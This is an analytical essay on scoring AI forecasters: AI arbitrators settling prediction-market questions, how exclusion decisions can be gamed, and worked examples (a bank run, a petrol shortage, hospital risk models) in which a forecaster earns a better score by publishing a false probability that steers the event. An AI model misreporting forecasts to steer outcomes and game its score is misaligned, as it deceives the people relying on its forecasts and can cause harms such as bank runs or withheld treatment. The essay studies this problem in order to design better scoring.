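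DeepSeek V3.1 agreed with UMA in 232 cases, or 89.58%. Qwen Max and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were close behind, while two versions of GPT-4o reached 78% and 71%. Qwen Max gave the same answer all three times in 96% of cases.

Wen and colleagues treat UMA's ruling as the truth, so their scores measure agreement with UMA rather than accuracy. UMA wrongly ruled Yes on the minerals deal, so a model would have earned a point for ruling Yes and none for correctly ruling No. If UMA was wrong in 5% of these disputes, and each had a correct Yes or No answer, DeepSeek's accuracy could be anywhere from 84.6%, if it repeated all of UMA's mistakes, to 94.6%, if it avoided them all. To find the actual figure, someone would have to investigate the cases independently, including those on which the model and UMA agreed.

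The 89.58% is hard to interpret for two other reasons. Wen and colleagues don't say how often a model would have matched UMA by always answering No. The instruction to ignore later information may also have failed sometimes, and an arbitrator that finds a report of UMA's ruling can agree with it without judging the question. Alur and colleagues estimate that 1.65% of their own search results revealed something from after the intended date, even though they had asked the search provider for older material.

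Kota's Yale thesis, *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (May 2026), tested whether several models together do better than one at settling prediction market questions. GPT-5 Nano, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3 settled 1,189 questions from Kalshi using the same search results. DeepSeek, the best single model, matched Kalshi's answer 82.42% of the time. A vote weighted by the models' confidence raised this only to 83.43%.

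Voting helped so little because the models often made the same mistakes. If three models were each right 82% of the time and their errors were independent, the majority would be right about 91% of the time. But the errors of Kota's models were correlated, with coefficients from 0.529 to 0.689. Letting the models debate reduced agreement with Kalshi to about 76%, which Kota attributes to confident models persuading others to abandon correct answers.

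He proposes using AI rulings only when all the models agree with high confidence, and sending the rest to people. This would settle 47% of the questions automatically, and those answers matched Kalshi's 97.87% of the time. The overall figures imply that the vote matched Kalshi on only about 71% of the remaining questions.

Kota's division of labour makes sense for a market that settles thousands of contracts, but a leaderboard needs more caution. A 2.13% error rate would add about two wrong answers per 100 questions, enough to reverse several of the leads in the first table above. Kalshi may be wrong in some of the mismatches, and both Kalshi and the models may be wrong in some of the matches. The errors would also be concentrated in certain topics, because agreement with Kalshi was above 92% on sports and finance but below 67% on cryptocurrency and companies.

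Using the same family of models to make forecasts and settle questions adds another risk. GreeneiBot2, which won Metaculus's spring bot tournament, used GPT-5 to search for information and read screenshots of pages linked in the questions. If Metaculus had also used GPT-5 to settle the questions, the model could have misread a page the same way both times and scored a wrong forecast as correct.

Such a mistake would favour a forecaster that made the same one. Suppose a forecaster that uses GPT-5 misreads a rule and gives Yes 95% when the right answer is No, while a rival reads the rule correctly and gives Yes 5%. If a GPT-5 arbitrator also misreads the rule and records Yes, the first forecaster scores 0.0025 and the rival 0.9025, where lower is better. Compared with a correct ruling, this moves the gap between their scores on that question by 1.8 in the first forecaster's favour, and the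 gap between their average scores over 100 questions by 0.018.

Choosing an arbitrator from a different company would reduce this risk but not remove it, since Kota's three models came from three companies and still shared many errors. The leaderboard could also have people check a random sample of the AI's rulings. The sample should include unanimous ones, because a misreading shared by all the models will produce a unanimous ruling.

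### Leaving out disputed questions

A leaderboard can leave out a question if it can't establish the right answer. Ideally it would do so before anyone made a forecast, but the models Wen and colleagues tested did little better than chance at predicting disputes from a contract's rules. ForecastBench uses a language model to screen questions, which may remove badly written ones, but this result suggests the screening won't catch most future disputes.

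The decision therefore has to come after the event, when developers know which exclusions would help them. Suppose an AI gives 95% to each of 100 events and is perfectly calibrated, so 95 of them happen. Its average Brier score is 0.0475. If its developer contests the five questions on events that didn't happen and persuades the organisers to drop two of them, the average improves to 0.030. This gain of 0.0175 is larger than any gap in the first table, even though every question was settled correctly. The developer may sincerely believe the complaints, since people look harder for flaws in questions they have lost on.

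The people who decide on exclusions should therefore not know what anyone forecast. This would be difficult for Metaculus, because its bots post their forecasts and reasoning publicly under each question, as Dhawka and colleagues describe. Metaculus itself also entered 62 of the 173 bots in the spring tournament, to compare models. There is no sign that these bots influenced any ruling, but an outside reviewer could more easily avoid seeing the forecasts.

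A fixed rule, such as dropping every Polymarket contract that someone has challenged, would be open to abuse. A challenge costs only a $750 bond, so a developer could pay to get a question removed when it was about to damage its score. Some developers also have money in prediction markets. FutureSearch, whose AI came fifth in the Metaculus Cup, had been betting on Kalshi with a portfolio that started at $100,000. The rule would also remove many sound questions, because voters often find only that an outcome was proposed too early.

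It would be better to treat a challenge as a reason to review the question. The organisers would publish the grounds for excluding a question before the first forecast. After the event, a reviewer would receive the original question, the rules and the evidence, but no forecasts, market prices or names of complainants. Developers could submit evidence. The reviewer should also examine a random sample of uncontested questions under the same standard, because otherwise losses would still receive more scrutiny than wins.

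When answers remain doubtful even after a fair review, the organisers can calculate the ranking in more than one way. Alur and colleagues did something similar when they worried that search results had revealed answers to their AI. They recalculated its score without the suspicious forecasts, and then with its forecast replaced by 50% on every question that had raised several warnings. Its Brier score rose from 0.1159 to 0.1161 and 0.1166 respectively, so the leaks could not explain its performance. Leaderboard organisers could likewise publish scores with the recorded answers, without the disputed questions, and with the disputed answers reversed. If the leader changes between versions, they should declare a tie.

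## A bank-run forecast: why scoring rules fail when the forecast moves the event

When a published forecast changes the event it is about, the problem is the forecaster's incentive rather than a wrong answer that a reviewer could correct. A forecaster that knows its influence can often score better by publishing a probability it doesn't believe.

Oesterheld and colleagues illustrate this with a newspaper whose AI publishes the probability of a run on a certain bank, in which so many depositors withdraw their money at once that the bank may be unable to pay. Readers consult the forecast when deciding whether to withdraw their own money. If the AI publishes a probability p, the true probability of a run becomes

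f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The formula is invented, but its results are plausible. A 30% forecast calms depositors a little, making the chance of a run 25%, while a 70% forecast alarms them, making it 72%.

At 10%, 60% and 90%, one of the brackets is zero, so f(p) equals p. These forecasts are fixed points, meaning they are still correct after people react to them. Oesterheld and colleagues use fixed points as their standard of honesty, because an AI that publishes one still believes it afterwards. Any other forecast becomes inaccurate once readers act on it.

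### The forecast with the best score

The table shows what the AI can expect from several forecasts. Lower scores are better.

| Published forecast | Chance of a run afterwards | Expected Brier score | Expected logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.1% | 0.081 | infinite |
| 3% | 8.2% | 0.078 | 0.32 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 | 0.33 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 | 0.67 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 | 0.33 |
| 97% | 93.6% | 0.061 | 0.25 |
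| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 | infinite |

The AI gets its best expected Brier score by publishing a 100% chance of a run. Depositors then rush to the bank, and a run follows about 19 times out of 20. If the AI had published 3%, the best-scoring of the low forecasts, the chance of a run would have been only 8%, but its expected score would have been worse.

As before, the expected Brier score is the event's uncertainty plus a penalty for misreporting, but the uncertainty now depends on the forecast:

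f(p)(1 − f(p)) + (p − f(p))².

The newspaper's AI can reduce the uncertainty by frightening depositors. Announcing a 100% chance of a run adds a misreporting penalty of 0.003 to its score, but it also makes a run nearly certain. That lowers the uncertainty part of the score to 0.051, from 0.090 at either the 10% or the 90% fixed point.

Using the logarithmic score would not save the bank. It rules out a forecast of exactly 100%, but the best-scoring forecast is still about 97%, with an expected score of 0.25 (lower is better). The best reassuring forecast, between 5% and 6%, has an expected score of 0.30.

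Requiring honesty wouldn't be enough either. The 10% and 90% forecasts are both accurate and have the same expected score, but the bank usually survives the first and the second usually makes it fail.

This forecaster's track record would also look excellent. If it gave a 100% probability of a run at each of 100 such banks, about 95 of the runs would occur. That is close to perfect calibration, and no one could tell from the record that most of those banks could have survived.

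### A petrol shortage

The scoring problem doesn't require a panic or several fixed points. Suppose an AI forecasts whether a town's petrol stations will run dry over a holiday weekend, and drivers who expect a shortage fill their tanks early. The chance of a shortage is

f(p) = 0.2 + 0.4p,

so it is 20% after a forecast of 0% and 60% after a forecast of 100%. The only fixed point is one third, or about 33%, where the expected Brier score is 0.222. For any forecast p, the expected score simplifies to 0.2 + 0.2p², which is lowest when p is zero. The AI therefore does best by publishing 0%, for a score of 0.200, although there will be a shortage on one such weekend in five.

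The false forecast does some good by lowering the chance of a shortage from 33% to 20%. But if an ambulance service believed the forecast, it would see no reason to store fuel. Whether the false forecast helps the town depends on who relies on it, which the score doesn't measure.

A scorer has a better chance of catching this misreport than the one about the bank, because events forecast at 0% would occur 20% of the time. But the record would need many such forecasts, and the scorer might have to examine them separately, since a large number of ordinary 0% forecasts about events the AI can't influence would hide the pattern.

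### Can a public forecast be correct?

Long before AI forecasters existed, economists asked whether a published forecast could be correct if people acted on it. Oskar Morgenstern, later a founder of game theory, argued in 1928 that this was impossible in economics. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) recounts his belief that any authoritative forecast would cause economic activity that changed the outcome and so invalidated the forecast.

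Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, replied with a model of prices. They distinguished private predictions, which can't affect events, from public ones, which can. Herbert Simon published a similar argument about election forecasts the same year. Such a forecast may attract voters to the likely winner (a bandwagon effect) or to the likely loser (an underdog effect).

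Both papers showed that at least one correct public prediction exists if the outcome stays within fixed limits and responds to the prediction without sudden jumps. For a single probability p, the proof is short. The difference f(p) − p can't be negative when p is 0 or positive when p is 1, because f(p) is also a probability. If f has no jumps, the difference must be zero for some p from 0 to 1, and that p is a correct forecast. In the bank example, the difference is 0.081 when p is 0 and −0.054 when p is 1. With more than two outcomes, the proof requires Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a result from topology.

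Finding the correct forecast is harder than proving that it exists. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) points out that Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster has to know how strongly people will believe the prediction. If drivers responded half as strongly to the petrol forecast, the chance of a shortage would be 0.2 + 0.2p and the correct forecast would be 25% instead of 33%. If the forecaster then gained a credential that doubled the drivers' response, 25% would be wrong, because publishing it would lead to a 30% chance of a shortage. The forecaster's earlier record wouldn't reveal the error, because fewer drivers reacted to those forecasts.

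Palacio-Vera also built a model in which people adjust their expectations after each mistake. Some people do the opposite of what they expect others to do, like drivers avoiding a road they think will be busy, while others copy what they expect others to do, like depositors in a bank run. With enough contrarians, a correct public forecast is possible whenever a correct private one is, even if the forecaster doesn't know how many people will believe it. When nearly everyone copies, the main obstacle is the forecaster's credibility.

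The assumption that reactions have no jumps is also open to doubt, because governments often act when a number crosses a threshold. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives the example of officials who impose social distancing if the forecast chance of a large Covid-19 wave exceeds 50%. If distancing always prevents the wave and nothing else does, a forecast above 50% makes the chance 0% and any other forecast makes it 100%, so no single number is correct. *On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) had already shown that, even in otherwise well-behaved economies, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it uses only a very narrow class of data. *Predictability and Reflexivity* (Grunberg, 1986) later claimed only that at least one correct prediction exists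 in most cases of self-defeating forecasts.

The forecaster can get around the threshold by publishing 50% or 50.1% at random, with equal probability. A wave then follows half the time, so the average forecast is almost exactly right. Checking the two forecasts separately would reveal the error, because a wave always follows 50% and never follows 50.1%, but a test that can't distinguish such close numbers would find none.

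Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, turned this kind of idea into a general result. Let y be the outcome, x the information known in advance, and c a test that gives more weight to some cases than others. A forecaster passes if

|E[c(x, p)(y − p)]| ≤ ε

for every test in a chosen collection, where E is the average and ε is a small allowance for error. Perdomo proved that an algorithm can find such a forecaster from n observed reactions, with an error that shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n. People's reactions may jump as sharply as they like. The method does need many comparable cases, which a newspaper writing about one bank doesn't have.

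Perdomo also showed that forecasts can pass all these tests and still explain none of the variation in outcomes. In the extreme case of a fully self-fulfilling forecast, the event's probability always equals the forecast, so f(p) = p. A forecast of 50% is then perfectly calibrated but has an expected Brier score of 0.25, the worst possible for this event. Forecasts of 0% and 100% are also perfectly calibrated, and both score a perfect 0. Calibration therefore gives a forecaster and its users no basis for choosing which outcome to bring about.

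### How far the best-scoring forecast can be from the truth

For a Yes-or-No event and the Brier score, calculus gives the condition for the best forecast between 0 and 1:

p − f(p) = f′(p)(p − ½).

Here f′(p) is the forecast's influence, meaning how many percentage points the true chance moves when the forecast rises by one point. An honest forecast makes the left side zero, but the right side is zero only if the forecast has no influence at that point or is 50%.

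Oesterheld and colleagues proved a more general version. For any smooth, strictly proper scoring rule, if the reaction curve f is drawn at random from a suitably broad range of smooth curves, the probability that the best forecast is a fixed point is zero. The result excludes forecasts that give some outcome a probability of exactly 0 or 1. Misreporting, as in the bank and petrol examples, is therefore the usual case, although the theorem alone allows the misreport to be tiny.

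They also derived a limit on its size. If L is the greatest strength of the influence, then

|p − f(p)| ≤ L × (a constant set by the scoring rule).

For Yes-or-No events, the constant is 0.5 under the Brier score and about 0.22 under the logarithmic score. L is 0.4 in the petrol example, so the Brier misreport can be at most 20 percentage points, which is the size of the misreport when the AI forecasts 0%. Under the logarithmic score, the AI would get its best expected score by publishing about 18%, which would make the true chance 27%. If L were only 0.02, the Brier misreport could be at most one percentage point. Most forecasts have few readers, so the problem is probably negligible for them.

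To see how large the errors might be with more outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues generated 1,000 random linear reactions to forecasts of an event with five possible outcomes, and obtained results for 948. The average distance between the best-scoring forecast and the true probabilities, treated as points in space, was 0.10. The petrol misreport is 0.28 by the same measure. Because the reactions were random, the average doesn't predict how real readers behave, but it suggests that sizeable errors don't require a carefully chosen example.

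### Can a better scoring rule solve the problem?

For events with two outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues proved that a designer who knows the maximum influence L can make the misreport as small as desired. They use a scoring rule in which higher scores are now better and an honest forecaster's expected score grows exponentially with p, as e^(Kp). The misreport is then at most L/K. With K set at 40, the petrol AI would publish 35% and the true chance would be 34%.

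The drawback is that the rule penalises the same mistake very differently depending on where it occurs. With K at 40, a small misreport near 67% is penalised almost 800 times as heavily as an equal one near 50%. An AI trained under this rule might learn to forecast well near 67% and badly near 50%. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that every rule with such a strong guarantee has this kind of imbalance, which grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks.

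The exponential rule would still lead the newspaper's AI to prefer a run, because higher fixed points get better expected scores. Replacing K with −K would reverse this and favour a forecast near 10%. A designer could do that to protect the bank, but would then be using the scoring rule to choose an outcome as well as to encourage accuracy.

No scoring rule gives such a guarantee when there are three or more outcomes, such as no run, a small run and a collapse. There are then always different forecasts that would earn the same expected score if each were true. Oesterheld and colleagues constructed a reaction in which moving from one of these forecasts towards another makes the event easier to predict, and the forecaster gains more from this than it loses by misreporting. For any scoring rule, some reaction of strength L causes an error at least proportional to L when L is small.

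Boeken and colleagues propose scoring an estimate of the squared gap between the forecast, p, and the true probability, f(p), which removes the reward for making an event more certain. A simple estimate is (p − y₁)(p − y₂), where y₁ and y₂ are two independent outcomes that follow the same forecast. Its average is (p − f(p))². But a bank has only one outcome on a given day, and treating two banks as a pair assumes that their depositors react identically. Forecasters could instead give a separate probability for each possible response, which is called conditional forecasting.

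### Chan's audits

Another approach is to penalise the misreport directly. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, modelled a forecaster who may be audited and fined, with both more likely the further the published forecast is from the true probability. In one of Chan's models, the chance of the event drifts from its original value towards the forecast. The petrol example fits this model, with an original chance of one third.

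Adding audits to the Brier score reduces the misreport but doesn't eliminate it. If the expected fine equals the squared difference between the forecast and the original chance, the petrol AI does best by publishing 27.8% instead of 0%. A fine ten times as large raises this to 32.7%, still below the honest 33.3%. Chan proved that no finite fine makes the honest forecast score best under any strictly proper rule, unless the original chance is 0%, 50% or 100%.

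Chan's solution is to stop paying for accuracy. The forecaster receives a fixed amount k whatever happens, minus the expected fine:

k − c × D(p, p₀).

Here p₀ is the original chance, c is the size of the fine, and D is the probability that the audit results in a fine. D is zero only when p equals p₀. Since the outcome doesn't affect the payment, the forecaster gains nothing by influencing it and does best by reporting p₀.

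But p₀ isn't always the forecast readers need. Chan also considered events that become less predictable after an extreme forecast, as when supporters of a candidate with a 90% chance stay home. In this model, publishing 90% reduces the candidate's true chance to 64%. The only nearby forecast that stays correct once published is about 78%. Chan's rule would reward 90%, the candidate's chance if nobody had seen the forecast.

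The audit also requires someone who can work out p₀. Chan acknowledges that a false forecast may look as plausible as the true probability, and that it is unclear how to fine an algorithm. A court could fine the company behind it, and an auditor could look for earlier drafts in which the AI gave a different number. But an AI trained only to score well might produce the published forecast directly, without any such draft. A leaderboard could not use the fixed payment as its score either, because every forecaster would tie, so a credential would have to be based on the audits.

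### Learning and steering

Whether an AI would misreport in these ways depends partly on how its developer trains it. In 2020 Perdomo, Zrnic, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt distinguished stable predictions from optimal ones, a distinction that Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain in their survey. A prediction is stable if no alternative would score better on the outcomes that follow the original prediction. It is optimal if no alternative would score better when each is scored on the outcomes it would itself cause. Under a strictly proper scoring rule, the stable forecasts are exactly the fixed points.

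For the petrol AI, 33% is stable and 0% is optimal. If the chance of a shortage stayed at 33%, forecasting 0% would worsen the expected Brier score from 0.222 to 0.333. But publishing 0% reduces the chance to 20%, which improves the score to 0.200. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner use "learning" for fitting the existing outcomes and "steering" for changing the outcomes to suit the forecast. A Brier score combines the two, so a reader can't tell from the score alone how much comes from each.

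A developer can lead an AI to the stable forecast by repeatedly retraining it to match the latest results, even without considering how the next forecast will change them. If the petrol AI starts at 0%, shortages occur 20% of the time, so after retraining it publishes 20%. That raises the chance to 28%, so it next publishes 28%, then 31%, and eventually settles at 33%. For a single probability, this process always reaches the stable forecast if L is below 1.

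The bank forecast has a maximum L of about 1.2, and the result of retraining depends on the AI's first forecast. Starting at 50% leads to 10%, while starting at 70% leads to 90%. The AI is honest at both 10% and 90% and isn't trying to cause a run, but an alarming first forecast can still lead to one.

### Would an AI forecaster misreport?

The results on misreporting assume a forecaster that knows how people will react and chooses the forecast with the best expected score after their reaction. Training on old questions doesn't directly reward choosing forecasts this way, because the outcomes were fixed before the AI made its forecasts. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that an AI trained this way may never learn to take its own influence into account. If it then forecasts events it can affect and correctly understands how its forecasts change them, it could settle on a fixed point.

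Training on live questions is riskier, because the AI's published forecasts can affect the outcomes that determine its reward. Even so, an AI would be slow to discover the advantage by trial and error. In the petrol example, publishing 0% instead of 33% gains only 0.022 per question, while individual scores vary far more by chance. The AI would need about 1,500 results for each forecast before the difference was twice its standard error. A language model that has learned the scoring rule could skip these trials by reasoning about how drivers will react, if its training has also led it to pursue good scores.

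The theorems can't show whether existing AI forecasters do this. In their simulations, Oesterheld and colleagues calculated the best-scoring forecasts directly instead of training a model to find them, and left experiments with training methods to future work. Such an experiment would need to vary whether people see the forecast while keeping the question and the scoring rule the same. If the AI consistently gave more extreme probabilities when it expected people to act on them, and those probabilities were less accurate but scored better, that would be good evidence of steering. A change in the forecast alone would not be enough evidence, because an honest forecaster also has to allow for its readers' reactions.

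## Forecasts that changed what people did: election odds, hospital risk models and AI forecasts

The reactions in the bank and petrol examples were invented, so we can't use them to judge how strongly people respond to real forecasts. A forecast can influence an event only if people believe it, act differently as a result, and change what happens by doing so. A weak response at any of these steps limits the total effect. Suppose readers raise their own estimate by half a point for every point added to a published probability, each extra point of belief makes another 0.2% of readers act, and each extra 1% who act moves the event's true probability by half a point. This makes the influence L equal to 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.05, and a forecaster would get the best Brier score by misreporting the probability by at most 2.5 percentage points.

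### How voters read a win probability

In 2016, published forecasts gave Hillary Clinton between a 70% and a 99% chance of beating Donald Trump, and she lost. Such probabilities look much more decisive than the polls behind them. Gelman (2020), in *so what about that claim that probabilistic election forecasts depress voter turnout*, describes a candidate polling at 52% with a margin of error of four points. Journalists used to call this a statistical tie. A margin of error is two standard errors, so the candidate is one standard error above 50%, which corresponds to an 84% chance of winning the vote.

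*Projecting Confidence* (Westwood, Messing and Lelkes, 2020) tested how people interpret the two formats. In the study, 4,151 members of a Pew Research Center survey panel read about a fictional Senate race in which one candidate shared their views. Each person saw that candidate's expected vote share, probability of winning, or both. The table compares the answers of people who saw a 55% vote share with those of people who saw the corresponding win probability, 87%.

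| Average answer | Shown a 55% vote share | Shown an 87% chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Expected share of the vote | 56.5% | 64.6% |
| Chance of winning | 59.6% | 69.9% |

People who saw the win probability expected a landslide. Some apparently confused it with the vote share, since 8.6% of those who saw only a win probability gave a vote share within one point of it. Because the formats were randomly assigned, the experiment is good evidence that how a forecast is presented changes what people believe.

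The formats were not strictly equivalent, however. Half of the people shown a vote share without a win probability also saw a margin of error of two points. By Gelman's arithmetic, 55% with that margin is five standard errors above a tie, which implies near-certain victory rather than an 87% chance of winning. The mismatch probably mattered little, because showing the margin didn't change people's judgments.

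### Does a confident forecast keep people from voting?

Westwood and colleagues then had 1,171 people each play five rounds of an online game in which voting cost $1. Players started with $15, joined a team at random, and saw a projected vote share and a win probability before deciding whether to vote. The instructions said these figures came from a poll of the players, but the researchers had drawn them at random. Members of the winning team gained $2, and members of the losing team lost $2.

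A win probability 20 points above or below even odds lowered voting by 3.4 percentage points, and one 40 points above or below lowered it by 6.9 points (95% confidence interval 3.6 to 10.2). The projected vote share had no detectable effect, but that estimate was imprecise. Raising a team's projected share from 50% to 60% could have had an effect anywhere from a fall in voting of about five points to a rise of about two.

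Winning instead of losing was worth $4, so voting, which cost $1, made financial sense only if the vote had more than a 25% chance of deciding the result. Many players voted when the chance was far lower, so they weren't calculating their best financial move. Telling them that their group had roughly 32 or 512 members made no difference. They seem to have had a rough sense of whether their vote might matter, and an extreme probability weakened it.

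Nate Silver, who founded the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight, objected that people in the survey were underconfident. He was right about the chance of winning, which people who saw 87% put at about 70% on average, but they also expected far too large a margin of victory. In an exchange that Gelman quotes, Matt Grossman suggested that turnout depends on whether a race feels like a toss-up. If so, expecting a landslide could keep people at home even if they think a win is less likely than the forecast says. Neither experiment tested this directly, because the survey measured beliefs and the game measured votes.

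Oleg Urminsky and Lucy Shen ran similar studies and also found that win probabilities produce more extreme beliefs. But they found no significant effect on people's intention to vote, even after pooling four studies with 854 participants. Westwood's team replied that intentions are a poor measure, since 93% of respondents in their own survey said they would vote, which left little room for a difference. Gelman considered the null result too noisy to settle the question and concluded that he didn't know whether forecasts could swing an election.

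Urminsky also noted that the damage is limited. A win probability near 50% hardly distorts anyone's beliefs about a close race, and when the distortion is large, the leader is usually so far ahead that lost votes won't matter. The danger is therefore a confident forecast about a race that is actually close, as in 2016.

Some evidence comes from real elections. Westwood and colleagues cite a natural experiment in French overseas territories, where turnout was 12 percentage points lower when people voted after the release of exit polls. A 90% forecast should have a smaller effect, because an exit poll leaves little doubt about the result. Westwood and colleagues also cite field experiments in which telling people by telephone that a race was close raised turnout among those reached, while postcards with similar messages had no detectable effect, perhaps because many recipients never read them.

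### From turnout to the result

Lower turnout changes the winner only if one side loses more votes than the other. In the game, the researchers found no evidence that players reacted differently when their own team was the favourite. Their argument that forecasts may have hurt Clinton relies instead on the left-leaning audiences of the main forecasting sites and on the survey, in which win probabilities affected people's certainty more when their preferred candidate was ahead.

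A small effect on turnout can decide a close election. In a tied race with 60% turnout on both sides, a candidate would lose by about 1.2 percentage points if a fifth of their supporters reacted as strongly as players who saw a 90% forecast, and nobody else reacted. Clinton lost Pennsylvania, Michigan and Wisconsin by less than that. But the calculation assumes how many people reacted, and it assumes they reacted as strongly as people did in a game with $1 votes. In *Response to FiveThirtyEight’s Podcast about our paper, “Projecting confidence”*, the researchers say their work can't show whether forecasts decided the election.

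Forecasts might also have influenced officials. James Comey, then director of the FBI, later said he had been certain Clinton would win when he told Congress he was reopening the investigation into her emails. This is evidence that a belief about the winner affected an important decision. It doesn't show that his belief came from a probabilistic forecast, since Clinton also led in ordinary polls and most commentators expected her to win.

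Market odds now reach many of the same readers. *Price as Focal Point* (2026) argues that a published price affects people partly because they infer from it what others are likely to believe and do. Voters may then abandon a candidate who looks beaten, and journalists may use the price as shorthand for momentum. The paper claims only that the odds became part of the information politicians used, not that they caused a panic among party leaders.

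One wealthy trader can move a prediction market's price. *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Smart, Mark and colleagues, 2026) mentions a French trader whose $45 million bet on Trump temporarily pushed up his odds on Polymarket in 2024. In the paper's simulations, a rich and biased bettor can distort the price for a while, and for longer if other traders follow it. But public opinion in the simulations moves at random and never responds to the price, so the results can't show whether voters would react. Smart and colleagues say that whether market prices influence elections is empirically unresolved.

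### Hospital risk models

A hospital may use a model to estimate each patient's risk of dying, so that doctors can decide whom to treat. Their treatment can then change the outcomes used to judge the model. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) prove that a model can harm patients and still appear to work well.

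In an invented example, 100 patients each have a 60% risk of dying under usual care, another 100 each have a 10% risk, and the model forecasts exactly these risks. The table shows how the model's scores change in two hospitals where doctors react to the forecasts in opposite ways. Discrimination is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who died had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen survivor, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

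| Doctors' reaction | Deaths among the 100 high-risk patients | Deaths among the 100 low-risk patients | Discrimination | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None: usual care for everyone | 60 | 10 | 0.77 | 0.165 |
| Extra treatment for high-risk patients | 10 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.215 |
| No treatment for high-risk patients | 90 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.135 |

In one hospital, extra treatment saves 50 lives, but the model now looks no better than guessing. In the other, doctors judge the high-risk patients hopeless and stop treating them, so 30 more people die and both scores improve. A hospital that chose between AI forecasters by either score would prefer the one whose forecasts led doctors to stop treating patients.

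A calibration check would show that something had changed at the second hospital, because 90% of patients died after a 60% forecast. But someone might conclude that the forecasts had been too low and retrain the model on the new outcomes. The model would then forecast 90%. It would be perfectly calibrated, and its average Brier score would improve to 0.09, but the higher forecast would give doctors a stronger reason to withhold treatment. The new forecast is another harmful fixed point, like the 90% forecast that brings down the bank.

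Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that a model well calibrated both before and after deployment is useless for decision-making, because it hasn't changed the outcomes. In the example, a 60% forecast can be accurate both times only if 60 of the 100 patients still die. A regulator who insisted on unchanged calibration would reject the model that saved 50 lives.

These are mathematical results, so they don't show how often doctors react in either way. To measure that, a hospital would need to compare patients whose doctors saw the forecast with similar patients whose doctors did not. Comparing death rates before and after the hospital adopted the model would be less reliable, because staffing, treatments and the mix of patients could also have changed.

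### Prices that move later prices

A forecast can also influence other forecasters. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, tested this by making random bets across 817 markets on Manifold between December 2023 and April 2024. Manifold's users mostly traded in the site's own currency, which they could convert into charitable donations. In about a third of the markets, the researchers bought Yes shares until the Yes price rose by five percentage points. In another third, they bought No shares until the Yes price fell by five points. They left the rest alone.

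The pushes were cheap because Manifold sets prices by formula. In a market that opened at 50%, the site holds y Yes shares and n No shares, sets the price at n/(n + y), and keeps yn constant after each trade. If it holds 1,000 of each, a buyer who spends 105.5 units on Yes shares raises n to 1,105.5 and lowers y to about 905, so the price rises to 55%. Rasooly and Rozzi avoided markets where a push would have cost more than 200 units, then worth $2.

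The bets immediately moved prices in the two pushed groups about 10 points further apart. The effect was still 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60. Earlier researchers had mostly expected other traders to undo such pushes quickly.

A price's failure to recover fully doesn't prove that traders believed the new price. Rasooly and Rozzi simulated a market whose traders never changed their beliefs, and the price recovered only about 40% of the way. The traders disliked risk and had limited money, so they didn't bet enough to restore it. On Manifold, 44% of the gap had disappeared after 60 days, and a lack of money or interest could also explain why the rest remained.

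There is weak evidence that some traders did learn from the price. Markets on questions that also appeared on Metaculus reversed 47% of the push in a week, compared with 23% for other markets. Traders who can look up a second estimate have less need to trust the market price. But chance could plausibly explain the difference. Questions on both sites may also attract more attention, and markets with more traders reversed the push faster.

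The researchers repeated the experiment in 110 markets where users could exchange their winnings for dollars. They pushed prices by four points at an average cost of $15.72. The initial eight-point gap shrank substantially, but some of it remained six days later.

Neither experiment shows that pushing a market's price can change the event it forecasts. In the 46 original markets that had settled within 60 days, final prices were 8.6 points higher after an upward push than after a downward one. With so few markets, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −27 to +44 points, so the difference is almost no evidence either way.

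On election night in 2018, an error in a widely watched forecast seemed to move betting and bond markets. FiveThirtyEight's live model handled partial vote counts incorrectly and briefly gave Republicans a 60% chance of keeping the House of Representatives. Westwood and colleagues report that Republicans' odds on PredictIt, a betting site, then rose above 50% and that US government bond yields jumped by 0.02 to 0.04 percentage points. The timing suggests that traders copied the forecast, but they could also have misread the same early returns.

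Alur and colleagues tried agreement with market prices as a quick test of their AI. This is a doubtful measure of skill if traders can see the AI's forecasts. If an AI published its forecasts first and prices then moved towards them, it would get credit for agreement it had caused.

### Have AI forecasts influenced people?

If several AI systems make the same mistakes, people who consult more than one may take their agreement as confirmation and act on it. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for forecasts on 568 settled Metaculus questions. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Spiro calculates that three such models are worth about 1.3 independent forecasters, although the usual formula, k/(1 + (k − 1)r) for k forecasters with correlation r, gives 1.2.

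This correlation exaggerates how much the models' misjudgments have in common, because Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome (0 or 1), and the outcome is the same for every model. Suppose two forecasters answer questions whose true probability is 50%, and each typically misjudges it by 20 points, independently of the other. The variance of the outcome is 0.25 and the variance of each forecaster's misjudgments is 0.04, so their errors have a correlation of 0.25/(0.25 + 0.04), or 0.86, even though their misjudgments are unrelated. Spiro contrasts 0.77 with typical values of 0.1 to 0.3 among people, but a fair comparison would use the correlation between individual Metaculus forecasters on the same questions.

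Spiro also looked for signs that the models' answers had influenced people's forecasts. For 179 questions that were open when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Spiro compared the Metaculus crowd's forecast at the end of October with its first forecast after 1 February 2023. The crowd had moved slightly towards the models' answers. Because the crowd and the models might have been approaching the truth independently, Spiro controlled for the eventual outcome.

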